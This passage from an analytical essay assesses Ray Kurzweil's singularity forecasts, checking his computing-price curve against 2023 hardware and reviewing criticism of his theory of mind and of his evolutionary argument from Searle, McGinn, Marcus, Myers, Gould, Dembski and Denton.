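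Von Foerster probably did not expect the population to become infinite. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster's paper was partly tongue-in-cheek and that he thought some control would keep population within bounds. The paper discusses a "peoplo-stat", which would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family, and mentions laws and heavy taxes on larger families as possible means. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. Cohen's complaint that von Foerster overlooked people choosing to have fewer children is therefore fair as a criticism of the formula. It is a little unfair to the paper, in which von Foerster correctly identified a lower birth rate as the remedy but expected that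 governments would have to impose it.

The number of people added to the world's population each year has also stopped rising. It is now about 69 million, roughly the same as in 1963, when the population was a little over 3 billion and growing at 2.1% a year. *2024 UN World Population Prospects Key Facts* (Population Education, 2025) gives the UN's projection that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slowly decline.

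The formula failed because population stopped following the trend it described, so this case is evidence against acceleration, but only in population. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, extends the conclusion to technology. He argues that more people had meant faster technological progress, so the singularity was "cancelled" when population growth slowed. That follows if technology depends on population in the way Kremer described. The population figures alone can't establish his conclusion, because parents can choose to have two children instead of five without any loss of technology. Contraception is itself a technical advance that can slow population growth. So after the 1960s, population was no longer a usable measure of technological progress, whatever it had been before.

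### Kurzweil's equations for computing

Kurzweil derived his dates from the falling price of computing. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, solves the equations from the first section. In the basic version, dW/dt = cW, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, W, grows exponentially from its starting level, W₀:

W = W₀e^(ct)

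Computer power is proportional to knowledge, so it grows at the same rate. In the fuller version, dW/dt = cNW, the resources that people devote to computing also grow exponentially, as N = N₀e^(gt). The solution is then the double exponential

W = A·exp[(cN₀/g)·e^(gt)],

where A depends on the starting level.

The appendix then considers what happens if knowledge, W, grows at a rate proportional to W², or to any power of W above 1. Growth is then hyperbolic, with a mathematical singularity. Kurzweil rejected this because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. He preferred a growth rate proportional to W·log W, which also leads to a double exponential. He based the logarithm on an analogy with networks, whose value to each user, he argued, rises with the logarithm of their size. On this assumption, knowledge has to grow from a thousand to a million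 units for its percentage growth rate to double.

Feedback between computers and knowledge can therefore produce exponential, double exponential or hyperbolic growth, depending on a detail of the equation that nobody has measured. Kurzweil chose the double exponential partly because it seemed physically reasonable and partly because it matched his data, and the dates come from fitting that curve to the data.

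### The fitted curve and the hardware of 2023

For S, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, the fitted curve is

S = 10^(6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00).

In 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11, or −5, so $1,000 bought one calculation every 100,000 seconds, or a little over a day. By 2000 the 6 has risen to 20.4, making the exponent 9.4, and the doubling time shrinks throughout.

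| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

The curve reaches 10¹⁶, Kurzweil's figure for one human brain, in 2023 and 10²⁶, his figure for the human race, in 2049. By 2037, one cent buys the computing power of one brain.

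*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* lists hardware available in 2023, ranging from 5.2 × 10¹³ calculations per second per $1,000 for Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card to 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for its H100 chip. These figures are about 80 to 190 times below the 10¹⁶ forecast for that year, and the forecast curve had reached them by 2016 or 2017. When Kurzweil updated his chart for *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he put a Google machine at 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000, the same as the H100. He has since cited half a trillion per dollar for a newer Nvidia chip, which is still 20 times below the level forecast for 2023.

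The size of the shortfall depends on what counts as a calculation. As Epoch AI explains, a chip can do more operations per second when each number has fewer bits. The same H100 reaches 1.3 × 10¹⁴ with 8-bit numbers but half that with 16-bit ones. The table also seems to understate the RTX 4090's speed, because it lists the card's rating for 32-bit arithmetic, and the card is several times faster at 8 bits. Correcting this would narrow the gap but not close it. But comparing 8-bit operations with the 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic of older computers makes recent progress look faster than it was.

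Most of the error came from the curve, which gives 4.9 × 10¹⁰ calculations per second per $1,000 for 2005, when the book came out. Reaching 10¹⁶ by 2023 required nearly 18 doublings in 18 years. Real hardware reached 1.3 × 10¹⁴, a little over 11 doublings, or one about every 19 months. The price-performance of computing still improved more than 2,500-fold, and its yearly gains in absolute terms were far larger at the end of the period than at the start. But doubling times did not shrink as the curve predicted.

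The missed date therefore counts against Kurzweil's claim that proportional acceleration in computing would continue after 2005, but not against absolute acceleration or the earlier shortening of doubling times that Nordhaus and others measured. His newer book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, seems to describe slower progress. According to expanding.mind's summary, it puts the doubling time at about 16 months, which the 2005 curve had already reached in the early 1990s.

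The threshold is a separate source of error. According to the same appendix, simulating every neuron in more detail would take about 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times more than the figure Kurzweil used. On his curve, this delays the date by only eight years, to 2031, because progress by then is so fast. With a constant doubling time of 16 months, the delay is about thirteen years. A steep curve therefore makes a forecaster's dates look less sensitive to mistakes about the brain than they are.

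A forecast's threshold can also be too low. *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (Orf, 2026), a Croatian newspaper article, reports that in 1999 Kurzweil tied human-level AI to technology that could perform a trillion operations per second, which he expected in 2029. If that was the threshold, a $270 graphics card in the 2023 hardware table was already more than twenty times as fast. Computing would then have been well ahead of his schedule, and his only error would have been to think that a trillion operations per second were enough for human-level AI.

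### Kurzweil's standing dates

Kurzweil has not changed his two main dates. itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) reported in September that he still expects the first milestone around 2029 and a merger of human and machine intelligence by 2045, which could multiply human intelligence a millionfold.

If these dates depended only on the price of computing, they should now be later. In 2023, $1,000 bought 1.3 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second. If that figure doubled every 16 months, it would reach 10¹⁶ in about 2031. If it doubled every 2.6 years, the slower rate Rahman estimated for AI hardware in 2024, it would take until 2039. Even at the faster rate, $1,000 would not buy the computing power of the whole human race until the mid-2070s, rather than in 2049 as the 2005 curve projected. Anyone who still defends 2045 needs a reason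 other than that curve, such as better algorithms or AI that speeds up research.

The missed price forecast casts less doubt on the 2029 date for human-level AI, because building it doesn't require a $1,000 computer. By Kurzweil's own figure for 2023, hardware capable of 10¹⁶ calculations per second cost about $77,000, which is too much for most households but trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing. The missed forecast therefore mostly affects when ordinary people could own such a machine, not when someone could first build one. Even if human-level AI arrives in 2029, that won't show that the price curve was right, since developers can make up for slower hardware progress by spending more.

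## Criticism of Kurzweil's theory of mind

A computer as fast as a brain won't think without the right software, and Kurzweil expected engineers to get that software by working out how the brain operates. His forecasts therefore depend on a theory of mind as well as a trend in computing prices. The theory has two parts. The general part is that thinking is computation, so any machine that carries out the right computation would think too. The specific part is his account of that computation, which he called the pattern recognition theory of mind and set out in *How to Create a Mind* (2012).

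Philosophers, psychologists and biologists have attacked both parts of Kurzweil's theory of mind, often harshly. But steam engines and microchips improved without anyone knowing how minds work, so Kurzweil could be wrong about the mind and still be right that technological progress is accelerating. People can also accept only one of these claims. Kevin Drum, for instance, agreed with Kurzweil about intelligent machines but disputed his milestone chart.

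### 300 million pattern recognisers

Kurzweil describes the neocortex, the wrinkled outer layer of the brain, as containing about 300 million small modules that each respond to one pattern. He told Fortune magazine that a module has roughly 100 neurons (O'Keefe 2013, *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*), which makes about 30 billion in all.

The modules form a hierarchy. In an example from *Kurzweil's Phantasms* in First Things, one module responds to a vertical line and another to an oblong loop. Together they trigger a higher module, which recognises the letter P. Other modules recognise E, A and R, and a module above them recognises the word PEAR.

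Expectations also affect what the modules recognise. Suppose a smudge hides half of the last letter of APPLE. Half a letter might normally be too little to make the module for E fire, but after APPL an E is likely, so that module's threshold drops and it fires anyway. Some features of a pattern carry more weight than others. According to a review by the philosopher Colin McGinn, excerpted in Berfrois' *Mind Out*, Kurzweil thinks all parts of the neocortex work like this. Kurzweil uses this uniformity to explain why one region can take over another's job. It also lets him present an account of reading as a theory of the whole mind, since he regards pattern recognition as the essence of thought.

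McGinn remarks that the theory echoes Kurzweil's career inventing machines that recognise words. The basic idea also predates Kurzweil's book. First Things traces it to neural networks and, before them, to philosophers who explained thought as the association of simple ideas.

### Searle's Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle had attacked the general part of the theory long before, when he reviewed Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books in April 1999. In that book Kurzweil predicted that people would transfer their minds to computers within a few decades and live on as software. Searle accepted all of Kurzweil's claims about the growth of computing power for the sake of argument, but objected that computing power gives no reason to think that a machine is conscious or understands anything.

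Searle relied on a thought experiment he first published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he uses the rules to work out which symbols to pass back. If the rule book is good enough, nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. A computer running a program also manipulates symbols according to rules, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

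Searle applied the same reasoning to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, but he argued that it had no way of knowing that its symbols stood for chess pieces rather than, for example, dance steps.

Searle also accused Kurzweil of confusing simulation with duplication. Nobody expects a perfect computer simulation of a stomach to digest a pizza, and Searle saw no more reason to expect a simulated brain to be conscious. He had no objection in principle to an artificial brain, even one with a different chemistry. But it would have to duplicate the brain's power to cause consciousness, and he thought scientists had very little idea how the brain does this.

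Kurzweil replied in The New York Review of Books that May. He argued that the man in the room is only one component, like a computer's central processor, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he wrote. He also argued that a properly designed artificial stomach would digest the pizza. He said he was proposing a "functionally equivalent" re-creation of the brain, and that implants for deafness and Parkinson's disease already replaced parts of it in this way.

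Searle answered that the whole system has no more access to what the symbols mean than the man does. He also found the phrase "functionally equivalent" ambiguous. If only the answers count, a pocket calculator is functionally equivalent to a person doing sums, but it doesn't have the person's conscious thoughts.

The artificial stomach supports Searle's argument more than Kurzweil's, because it would digest food by breaking it down chemically, which no program can do. But simulating some activities also performs them. A computer that simulates an adding machine produces real sums, and it is unclear whether understanding is more like digestion or addition. Searle answers that the machine's voltages count as a sum only because people interpret them as one, but even if he is right, an engineer can use those sums to build a bridge.

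Searle's argument bears on machine consciousness and on uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer. If he is right, people who upload themselves may leave behind a convincing imitation that experiences nothing. The argument can't show that machines will be less capable than Kurzweil expects, because it assumes a room that gives perfect answers. It also doesn't count against the trend in computing, which Searle accepted.

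Uploading raises a further difficulty, which Kurzweil himself describes. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a selection of his essays, compares a person to the pattern water makes as it flows past a rock. The pattern persists while the water changes, just as a person persists while the body replaces its particles. This suggests that a copy of the pattern would be the same person. But Kurzweil says he might object if someone copied him in his sleep and then proposed to destroy the original, and he concludes that the copy would not be him, even though it shared his pattern. Replacing his brain bit by bit would have the same result as copying him and destroying the original, yet ordinary life also replaces his particles bit by bit. He leaves the puzzle unsolved, so uploading may not be a way to survive even if software can be conscious.

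### McGinn on neurons that recognise things

In "Homunculism", his March 2013 review of *How to Create a Mind*, McGinn charges that Kurzweil, like many neuroscientists, describes parts of the brain as if they were homunculi, or little people. In passages quoted in Piippo's *Neuroscience and the Homunculus Fallacy* (2013), McGinn argues that people recognise letters and receive messages, while neurons only undergo chemical and electrical changes. These changes make it possible for people to think, he argues, but one neuron does not literally send a signal to another.

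Joe Herbert, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, disagreed in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He wrote that groups of neurons do recognise and understand things, though nobody yet knows how, and that the brain generates the mind "as wings enable flight". He also thought that information exists whether or not anyone present can understand it. If he overheard a conversation in Polish, he would learn nothing from it, but it would still contain information.

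McGinn argued that both examples supported his own view. Wings enable a bird to fly, but the bird does the flying. Polish carries information because somebody understands it, even if Herbert doesn't. McGinn was willing to describe the brain as involved in information processing, as one might describe a telephone network, as long as everyone remembers that the information exists only for the people who use it.

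Kurzweil had already conceded part of this in 1999, when he wrote that none of his neurons understood English. He could restate his theory without homunculi by saying that a module fires when certain other modules have fired, and that a person with enough such modules can read. The restated theory would predict the same behaviour and give engineers the same design, but it would leave open why this activity comes with a mind, which McGinn thinks nobody can explain. His criticism therefore concerns consciousness and the explanation of thought, and gives no reason to expect a machine built to Kurzweil's design to fail to read.

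### Marcus on whether the theory is enough to build a mind

The psychologist Gary Marcus questioned whether the design would work. He reviewed the same book for The New Yorker in 2012, in "Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind", and discussed his criticism that December in an interview with the blogger Nikola Danaylov, who later summarised Marcus's position for the Lifeboat Foundation (Danaylov (2012), in *Gary Marcus on AI*). Marcus held that intelligence is more than matching patterns, and that making systems larger would not alone produce real AI. He described the mind as a kluge, an untidy collection of parts that evolution patched together. If so, no single kind of module can explain it, however many copies the brain contains.

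Other reviewers also doubted that Kurzweil had found the secret his subtitle promised. Prospect's *Delusions of a "besotted technophile"* (2013) complained that he did not explain how to make a mind. Ari Schulman, whose review The New Atlantis quotes, called the theory a minor variation on ideas that Kurzweil had used decades earlier to build text-recognition systems. Schulman acknowledged that these techniques had produced remarkable results, but only on specialised tasks.

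That limitation no longer holds. Neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text now write software, hold conversations and prove theorems, so large-scale pattern learning has achieved much more than Kurzweil's critics expected in 2012. Danaylov nevertheless thinks the field has come to accept Marcus's view, because AI companies now combine neural networks with other methods. Some evidence supports him. AI progress sped up in 2024, around the time companies began training models to reason at length, and the strongest mathematical results come with proofs that Lean, a conventional program, can check. This evidence doesn't show how far AI would have advanced through scale alone.

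Marcus's criticism bears on how to build AI. If one kind of module isn't enough, engineers need other components, and finding them may take time. But Marcus favors hybrid systems, so he assumes these components can be found, and his argument isn't about how fast technology has improved so far.

### Myers and the million lines of code

In August 2010 the biologist PZ Myers attacked Kurzweil's plan to reverse-engineer the brain, meaning to work out its design well enough to reproduce it in software. Myers was responding to a news report of a talk in which Kurzweil estimated how much software this would take. His post on Freethought Blogs quotes the calculation:

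- the human genome has 3 billion base pairs, or 6 billion bits, which is about 800 million bytes;
- removing repetition compresses this to about 50 million bytes;
- about half of that describes the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code.

Kurzweil assumed that the genome contains the design of the brain. Myers called this completely wrong. The genome supplies the materials and some of the rules, but the brain takes shape as billions of cells interact with one another and with their surroundings. For example, the protein RHEB has 184 amino acids, and Myers estimated that Kurzweil's method would reduce it to about 12 bytes of code. Biologists can't tell from those bytes what the protein does. They had to find out by experiment how it interacts with other proteins and helps control how cells multiply.

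Kurzweil answered that the report had misrepresented him. He had given himself two decades, not one, to understand the brain's basic principles, and he had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome. He had mentioned the genome only to show that the brain's design is simpler than many people think, since some had claimed it would take trillions of lines of code. He added that the brain repeats the same parts many times. One module in the cerebellum, which helps people catch a ball, occurs about ten billion times, and at the time he estimated that the cortex had about a billion modules.

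Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, replied that he had never made an issue of the timescale, although an addendum to his first post calls it absurd. He accepted that Kurzweil was not proposing to decode the genome, but thought the argument for simplicity was just as bad, since counting the transistors in a processor doesn't show how complicated its software is. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) set the misreporting aside and also faulted the argument from the genome.

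Kurzweil is right that a complicated thing can have a short description. A program of a few lines can print a billion digits of pi. But the program is useless to someone who doesn't know the language it is written in, and biologists only partly know how cells turn a genome into a brain. The genome is also too small to list the brain's hundred trillion connections. At one byte per connection, the list would be four million times as long as Kurzweil's 25 million bytes. Growth and experience have to supply the rest. Kurzweil accepts that an artificial brain would need an education, so his million lines would describe a newborn brain at best.

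Myers's better objection is that Kurzweil bases his date on exponential growth in knowledge of the brain but gives no starting value. If understanding doubles every year and scientists understood 1% of what they needed in 2010, they would understand all of it within seven years. Starting from a millionth, they would need 20 years, and from a billionth, 30. Without a way to measure understanding, there is no reason to prefer any of these dates.

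This weakness doesn't show that the work will take very long, and Myers offered no measurement either. He wrote that nobody with any knowledge of the field expected to understand the brain within ten years. In reply, one of his readers cited the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who had said a simulation of the whole human brain was possible in ten years. No working simulation of a human brain existed ten years later, so Myers had reason to be cautious. Kurzweil's two-decade forecast runs until 2030.

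Myers denied defending the idea of a non-physical mind. He regards the brain as a kind of computer and sees no problem in principle with replicating it. His criticism concerns copying the brain as a route to AI, and when that might succeed. It doesn't apply to machines that work differently from brains, or to the growth of computing power.

### How far the brain's capacity moves the date

Critics can also dispute how much computing power the brain has. In a 2005 Forbes article, summarised in The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), Kurzweil estimated that 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough to reproduce the functions of every brain region. *The Singularity Is Near* puts the human brain's limit between that figure and 10¹⁹, his estimate for simulating the neurons in detail.

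The higher figure moves the date on Kurzweil's price curve only from 2023 to about 2031. The exponent in the curve's formula is 6 × 3.4ˣ − 11, where x is the number of centuries since 1900. A thousandfold increase in the estimate adds 3 to the exponent, so 3.4ˣ has to rise by 0.5. The table applies the same calculation to two more estimates.

| Calculations per second in a brain | Value of 3.4ˣ | Date on Kurzweil's curve |
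|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 4 | 2013 |
| 10¹⁶ | 4.5 | 2023 |
| 10¹⁹ | 5 | 2031 |
| 10²² | 5.5 | 2039 |

If a critic proved that the brain is a thousand times more powerful than Kurzweil thought, Kurzweil's predicted date would change but his curve would not. He fitted the curve to the speed and price of calculating machines, and used the brain's capacity only to pick a point on it.

In 2001 Kurzweil defended his forecast by arguing that estimates many times higher or lower would shift the date by relatively few years. That is true only if growth is as fast as he assumed. At Rahman's doubling time of 2.6 years for AI hardware, a thousandfold increase takes 26 years.

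The date of the Singularity depends on a second threshold, which has even less to do with the brain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how Kurzweil arrived at 2045. He expected the world to spend $1 trillion a year on computing by 2030, enough to buy a billion computers at $1,000 each. In the early 2030s, each would perform 10¹⁷ calculations per second, so one year's production would total 10²⁶, his estimate for all human brains combined. He put the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when a single computer would perform 10²⁶ calculations per second and a year's production would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

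AI Impacts sees no clear reason to wait until the factor reaches a billion, since adding the equivalent of the whole human race every year in the early 2030s would presumably be disruptive enough. It also points out that Kurzweil never converts his claim about exponentially growing knowledge of the brain into years. He therefore hasn't shown that the software will be ready when the hardware is. This is a bigger gap than any uncertainty about the brain's capacity, because rapidly falling hardware prices can make up for a lack of computing power within years but can't supply a missing design.

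### If machines could not do research

A theory of mind is irrelevant to past acceleration, since people did the inventing. It matters more for the future, because machines that do research could make up for slower population growth and the falling productivity of human researchers. If machines could not do research at all, the main remaining reason to expect further acceleration would be that more people might become researchers.

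None of the four critics shows this. The room in Searle's thought experiment gives perfect answers in Chinese, and a similar room could presumably give good answers in chemistry. McGinn objects to describing neurons as if they were people. Myers thinks a brain can in principle be replicated. Marcus comes closest, but he doubts only one particular design for AI.

The AI systems of 2026 can do at least some research. They have proved famous conjectures in mathematics and do much of the engineering in AI research. Whether machines can do all of the work of research is still open. Models fell well short of human researchers in the trials by Epoch AI and others, and those results are better evidence of how soon AI could speed up technology in general than any argument about the Chinese Room.

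The successes don't confirm Kurzweil's theory of the neocortex. Herbert, in his letter about McGinn's review, also accused Kurzweil of confusing analogues with homologues. Analogues do the same job, like the wings of a bird and a fly, while homologues share an origin, like a bird's wing and a human arm. Computers and brains may both recognise patterns but do so in different ways. Today's language models loosely resemble his theory because they consist of many similar units arranged in layers. But their designers did not copy them from scans of the neocortex, the route Kurzweil considered most compelling.

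Another possibility he mentioned in his 2001 essay turned out to be closer to what happened. Engineers would combine neural networks with other methods, and by the 2010s computers would be able to read and understand documents by themselves. People could then have them read all the world's literature. The timing was somewhat early, but companies later trained language models on vast collections of text. This counts in his favour as a forecaster of AI. It also makes his theory of the brain less important to his forecast, because engineers made a lot of progress without it.

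A proof or a working program can't show whether the machine that produced it is conscious. Searle had assumed from the start that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted. Kurzweil thinks people will come to accept machines as conscious because the machines behave like people, but he calls this a political and psychological prediction that science can't verify. He believes no objective test for consciousness is possible without built-in philosophical assumptions.

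## Criticism of Kurzweil's view of evolution

Kurzweil expects machines to keep improving even after engineers reach the limits of any particular way of building them. He bases this on a theory that technology continues biological evolution, and that both speed up because each stage builds on the results of the one before.

In *Kurzweil's Law* (2004), Kurzweil describes evolution as a series of steps. Cells came first. DNA then recorded life's designs, so later evolution could build on earlier successes. The Cambrian explosion, a burst of animal evolution a little over 500 million years ago, settled the main body plans, after which organs such as the brain could develop faster. Eventually one species had both reason and an opposable thumb, and its technology took over from biological evolution. The first steps took billions of years, the Cambrian ones tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens*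 a few hundred thousand. Stone tools took tens of thousands of years to come into wide use, and the printing press took about a century. In *Partisan Review* (2002), Kurzweil counts language among the early technologies and calls it the most important.

Kurzweil concludes that "order", which he defines as information that fits a purpose, increases exponentially in any evolutionary process. In biology, the purpose is survival. Order differs from the amount of data, since doubling the length of a recording of radiation from space adds no order. It also differs from complexity, because a simpler theory may serve its purpose better than a complicated one.

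That conclusion needs a unit of measurement, and Kurzweil doesn't supply one. He can measure computers in calculations per second per dollar, but for living things he has only the dates of milestones. Bacteria have survived for more than three billion years, so by his definition their genes fit the purpose of survival extremely well. It is unclear whether human genes fit it better, let alone how many times better.

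The theory is nevertheless important to his forecasts. Critics of exponential trends often cite the rabbits brought to Australia, which multiplied until food and space ran short. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process draws on just two resources, its own growing order and the disorder around it, and that neither will run out soon. He argues that any single method of computing follows an S-curve and levels off, but that evolution will produce another. Searle's review in The New York Review of Books quotes Kurzweil's promise that a new technology will "pick up where Moore's Law will have left off, without missing a beat".

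### A list of milestones for cows

PZ Myers, the biologist who criticized Kurzweil's plan to reverse-engineer the brain, also objected to the biological half of the milestone chart. After the first animals, the chart follows the human lineage through mammals and primates. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011), Myers points out that a biologist could find similar divisions in the ancestry of cows, which shared our first few billion years of evolution. He asks whether cows were on course to the Singularity too, and whether they still are.

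The ancestors of people and cattle went their separate ways roughly 90 million years ago. With approximate dates for what came afterwards, the two lists look like this:

| Human line | Years ago | Cattle line | Years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primates | 60 million | Even-toed hoofed mammals | 55 million |
| Apes | 25 million | Family of cattle and antelopes | 20 million |
| Genus *Homo* | 2.5 million | Aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle | 2 million |
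| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | Domestic cattle | 10,000 |

The gaps shrink in both columns. The cattle column would also lie close to a straight line on Kurzweil's axes, although cattle evolution was not leading toward computers. The gaps shrink partly because each list narrows to smaller and more recent groups, as any family tree does when someone traces it to a single living species.

Kurzweil could answer that the chart only has to follow whichever lineage was furthest ahead, since one species with technology is enough. This is fair, because people did need cells, backbones and large brains before they could build computers, and it doesn't matter that cows needed some of the same things. But it means he picked the lineage after seeing where it led. The chart then shows only how long our own ancestors took to reach the first tools, which is a much smaller claim than a law of evolution.

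World of Weird Things' *ray kurzweil's exponential mythology* (2009) similarly criticizes the chart for leaving out other intelligent animals, such as dolphins, chimpanzees, parrots and wolves, along with evolutionary dead ends and mass extinctions. On extinctions, Kurzweil responds that a large asteroid impact adds to the chaos for a while but ends up deepening the order that evolution creates. Mammals did flourish after the dinosaurs died out. But if a catastrophe counts as a contribution to progress, it is hard to think of anything in the fossil record that would count against the theory.

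### Does evolution have a direction?

The argument about cows is part of an older one about whether life tends to become more complex. Nobody disputes that the most complex organisms alive today are more complex than anything that lived three billion years ago. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that this increase would have happened even if evolution did not favour complexity.

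Life had to begin near the minimum level of complexity, because nothing much simpler than a bacterium can live on its own. From there, random change could spread only toward greater complexity. Gould compared it to a drunkard who staggers along a pavement with a wall on one side and a gutter on the other. He steps left and right equally often, but the wall blocks him on one side, so he eventually falls into the gutter.

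Suppose 16 lineages start at complexity 1, the lowest possible. In each round, half the lineages at each level move up by one and half move down by one, except that those at 1 stay there instead of moving down. After four rounds, six lineages are at 1, four at 2, four at 3, one at 4 and one at 5. The average has risen from 1 to about 2.2 and the maximum to 5, but the most common level is still 1. Gould thought the history of life looked much like this. Bacteria have always been the most common organisms, and we notice the trend because we are among the most complex.

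His argument further weakens Kurzweil's case because this kind of random spreading slows down. The typical distance from the wall grows with the square root of time, so going twice as far takes four times as long. The spreading would accelerate only if the steps became larger or the number of lineages grew quickly, and either change would need its own explanation.

The biologist Daniel McShea showed in the 1990s how to test the idea. He called a trend passive if it arises only because there is a boundary on one side, and driven if lineages tend to move in one direction wherever they start. The average and the maximum can rise in both cases, so the test is how lineages far from the boundary move. In the example, those at 3 move up and down equally often, so the trend is passive. If three quarters of them moved up, it would be driven. One can also check whether the minimum rises, as it usually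 would in a driven trend. McShea measured how much the bones of the spine differ from one another in several groups of mammals, compared ancestors with their descendants, and found no general tendency towards greater complexity.

Other evidence does point to driven trends, at least in some groups. Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills reported in 2008 that crustaceans had evolved more kinds of limb in many separate lineages, which is hard to attribute to luck in a single lineage. Heim and colleagues found in 2015 that the average marine animal had become about 150 times larger since the Cambrian, more than random drift could explain in their simulations. But size isn't complexity, and most of the increase came from groups of already large animals that split into more kinds. Evolutionary arms races, in which faster predators favour faster prey and vice versa, are a plausible cause of driven trends.

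Kurzweil's best support probably comes from John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, whose *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995) describes a handful of changes in how life stores and passes on information. They include the origins of chromosomes, complex cells, many-celled organisms and human language. Several opened up new possibilities, much as Kurzweil says of DNA and computer-aided design. But Maynard Smith and Szathmáry saw no theoretical reason to expect lineages to grow more complex over time, and no evidence that they generally do. Most lineages never went through the later transitions, and bacteria didn't go through the middle ones either.

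McShea later came to think that complexity does have a natural tendency to increase. In *Biology's First Law* (2010), he and the philosopher Robert Brandon compared organisms to a new picket fence, whose identical pickets become more and more different as each collects its own stains and cracks. The parts of an organism should likewise become more different unless selection prevents it. This would be a driven trend, but not necessarily one toward better organisms. McShea and Brandon mean complexity without regard to purpose, and Kurzweil's argument depends on purpose.

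Biologists haven't settled how much of the trend is driven, and it may differ between limbs, spines and body size. Kurzweil's argument requires acceleration as well as a direction. Average size has increased 150-fold since the Cambrian, which is about one doubling every 75 million years, but a group could keep growing at that rate indefinitely without the doublings becoming more frequent. Even the biologists who believe most firmly in evolutionary progress don't generally claim that it follows an exponential law.

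### Dembski and Denton

*Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002), which collects essays by critics and Kurzweil's replies, includes a more radical attack. Its editor, Jay Richards, worked at the Discovery Institute, a Seattle organisation known for promoting intelligent design, the view that life shows signs of having been designed. The contributors included the mathematician and philosopher William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, and the biochemist Michael Denton, who had written a well-known book against Darwinism.

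Dembski's chapter grew out of his 1999 First Things article *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, which argues that people are not machines. In his view, a machine is nothing more than its physical parts, so a replica of it is the same machine and its past makes no difference. He imagines a murderer whose brain changes, just before death, into an exact copy of Mother Teresa's. If the man is a machine, only the current state of his brain counts, and Dembski thinks this isn't true of a person. This argument concerns moral character and the soul, so someone could accept it and still agree that machines are improving at a rising rate.

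*The Primacy of the First Person*, Dembski's reply to Kurzweil, breaks Kurzweil's case into seven steps. The first three are that material evolution produced human minds, that it did so by random change and natural selection, and that the same method works in computers. The other four are that computers will soon match the brain in complexity, that suitable programs will then make them more capable than people, that those programs consist of the right patterns, and that evolutionary computation and neural networks can supply those patterns.

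Dembski objects to the first two steps by saying that the origin of life remains a mystery and that Darwinian accounts of how cells evolved lack detail. He quotes the cell biologist Franklin Harold, who did write that there were no detailed Darwinian accounts of the evolution of any biochemical system. But Harold's sentence begins by rejecting intelligent design as a matter of principle, and mainstream biologists also reject it. The origin of life is an open problem, but fossils, genomes and direct observation provide evidence that species share ancestors and that natural selection shapes them. These objections therefore do little to weaken Kurzweil's view.

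Dembski's point about the third step doesn't depend on whether nature was designed. Evolutionary computation starts with many candidate solutions to a problem, scores them, and makes varied copies of the best ones. Someone has to write the scoring rule, and Dembski argues that for hard problems most of the engineer's knowledge has to go into it. Kurzweil says nearly the same thing in *Kurzweil's Law*, where he calls defining the problem the key to an evolutionary algorithm. If they are right, a computer that evolves better designs still depends on people who know what they want, and the process only loosely resembles natural evolution.

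On the remaining steps, Dembski argues that matching every state of a brain to a state of a computer wouldn't show that the computer can do what the brain does. Every spoken word has a written counterpart, he says, but a list of the pairs doesn't explain how people communicate. He also pointed out that the software of his day understood language no better than a three-year-old, but that evidence no longer holds. He had wanted to see complex inventions that work only if all their parts are in place, and AI now writes long proofs that fail if one step is missing.

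Denton's chapter contrasts organisms with machines. People assemble a machine from existing parts, whereas an organism grows, and its parts shape one another as they form. His favourite example is protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds itself, and the final position of each one depends on all the others, so nobody can build the shape piece by piece like a clock. Denton concludes that if life isn't mechanical, there is little reason to believe that machines can have minds.

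Kurzweil accepted much of the contrast but thought it described only the machines of the time. In his view, engineers could learn and apply organisms' methods, and he was already using some of them in pattern recognition. In ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat* (2002), an online discussion of the book, he said that nonbiological systems can emulate anything in biological ones, and that no clear boundary separates the two. He replied to Dembski that if human intelligence really had an extra, immaterial ingredient, he would like to know where he could get some. Dembski answered that the "I" who wanted it was the ingredient.

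Later progress on protein folding favors Kurzweil. In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI system made by DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods can measure them, even though every part of the folding process depends on every other. AlphaFold doesn't fold proteins itself, and Denton could object that predicting a protein's shape is different from creating an organism.

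### Thomas Ray and digital evolution

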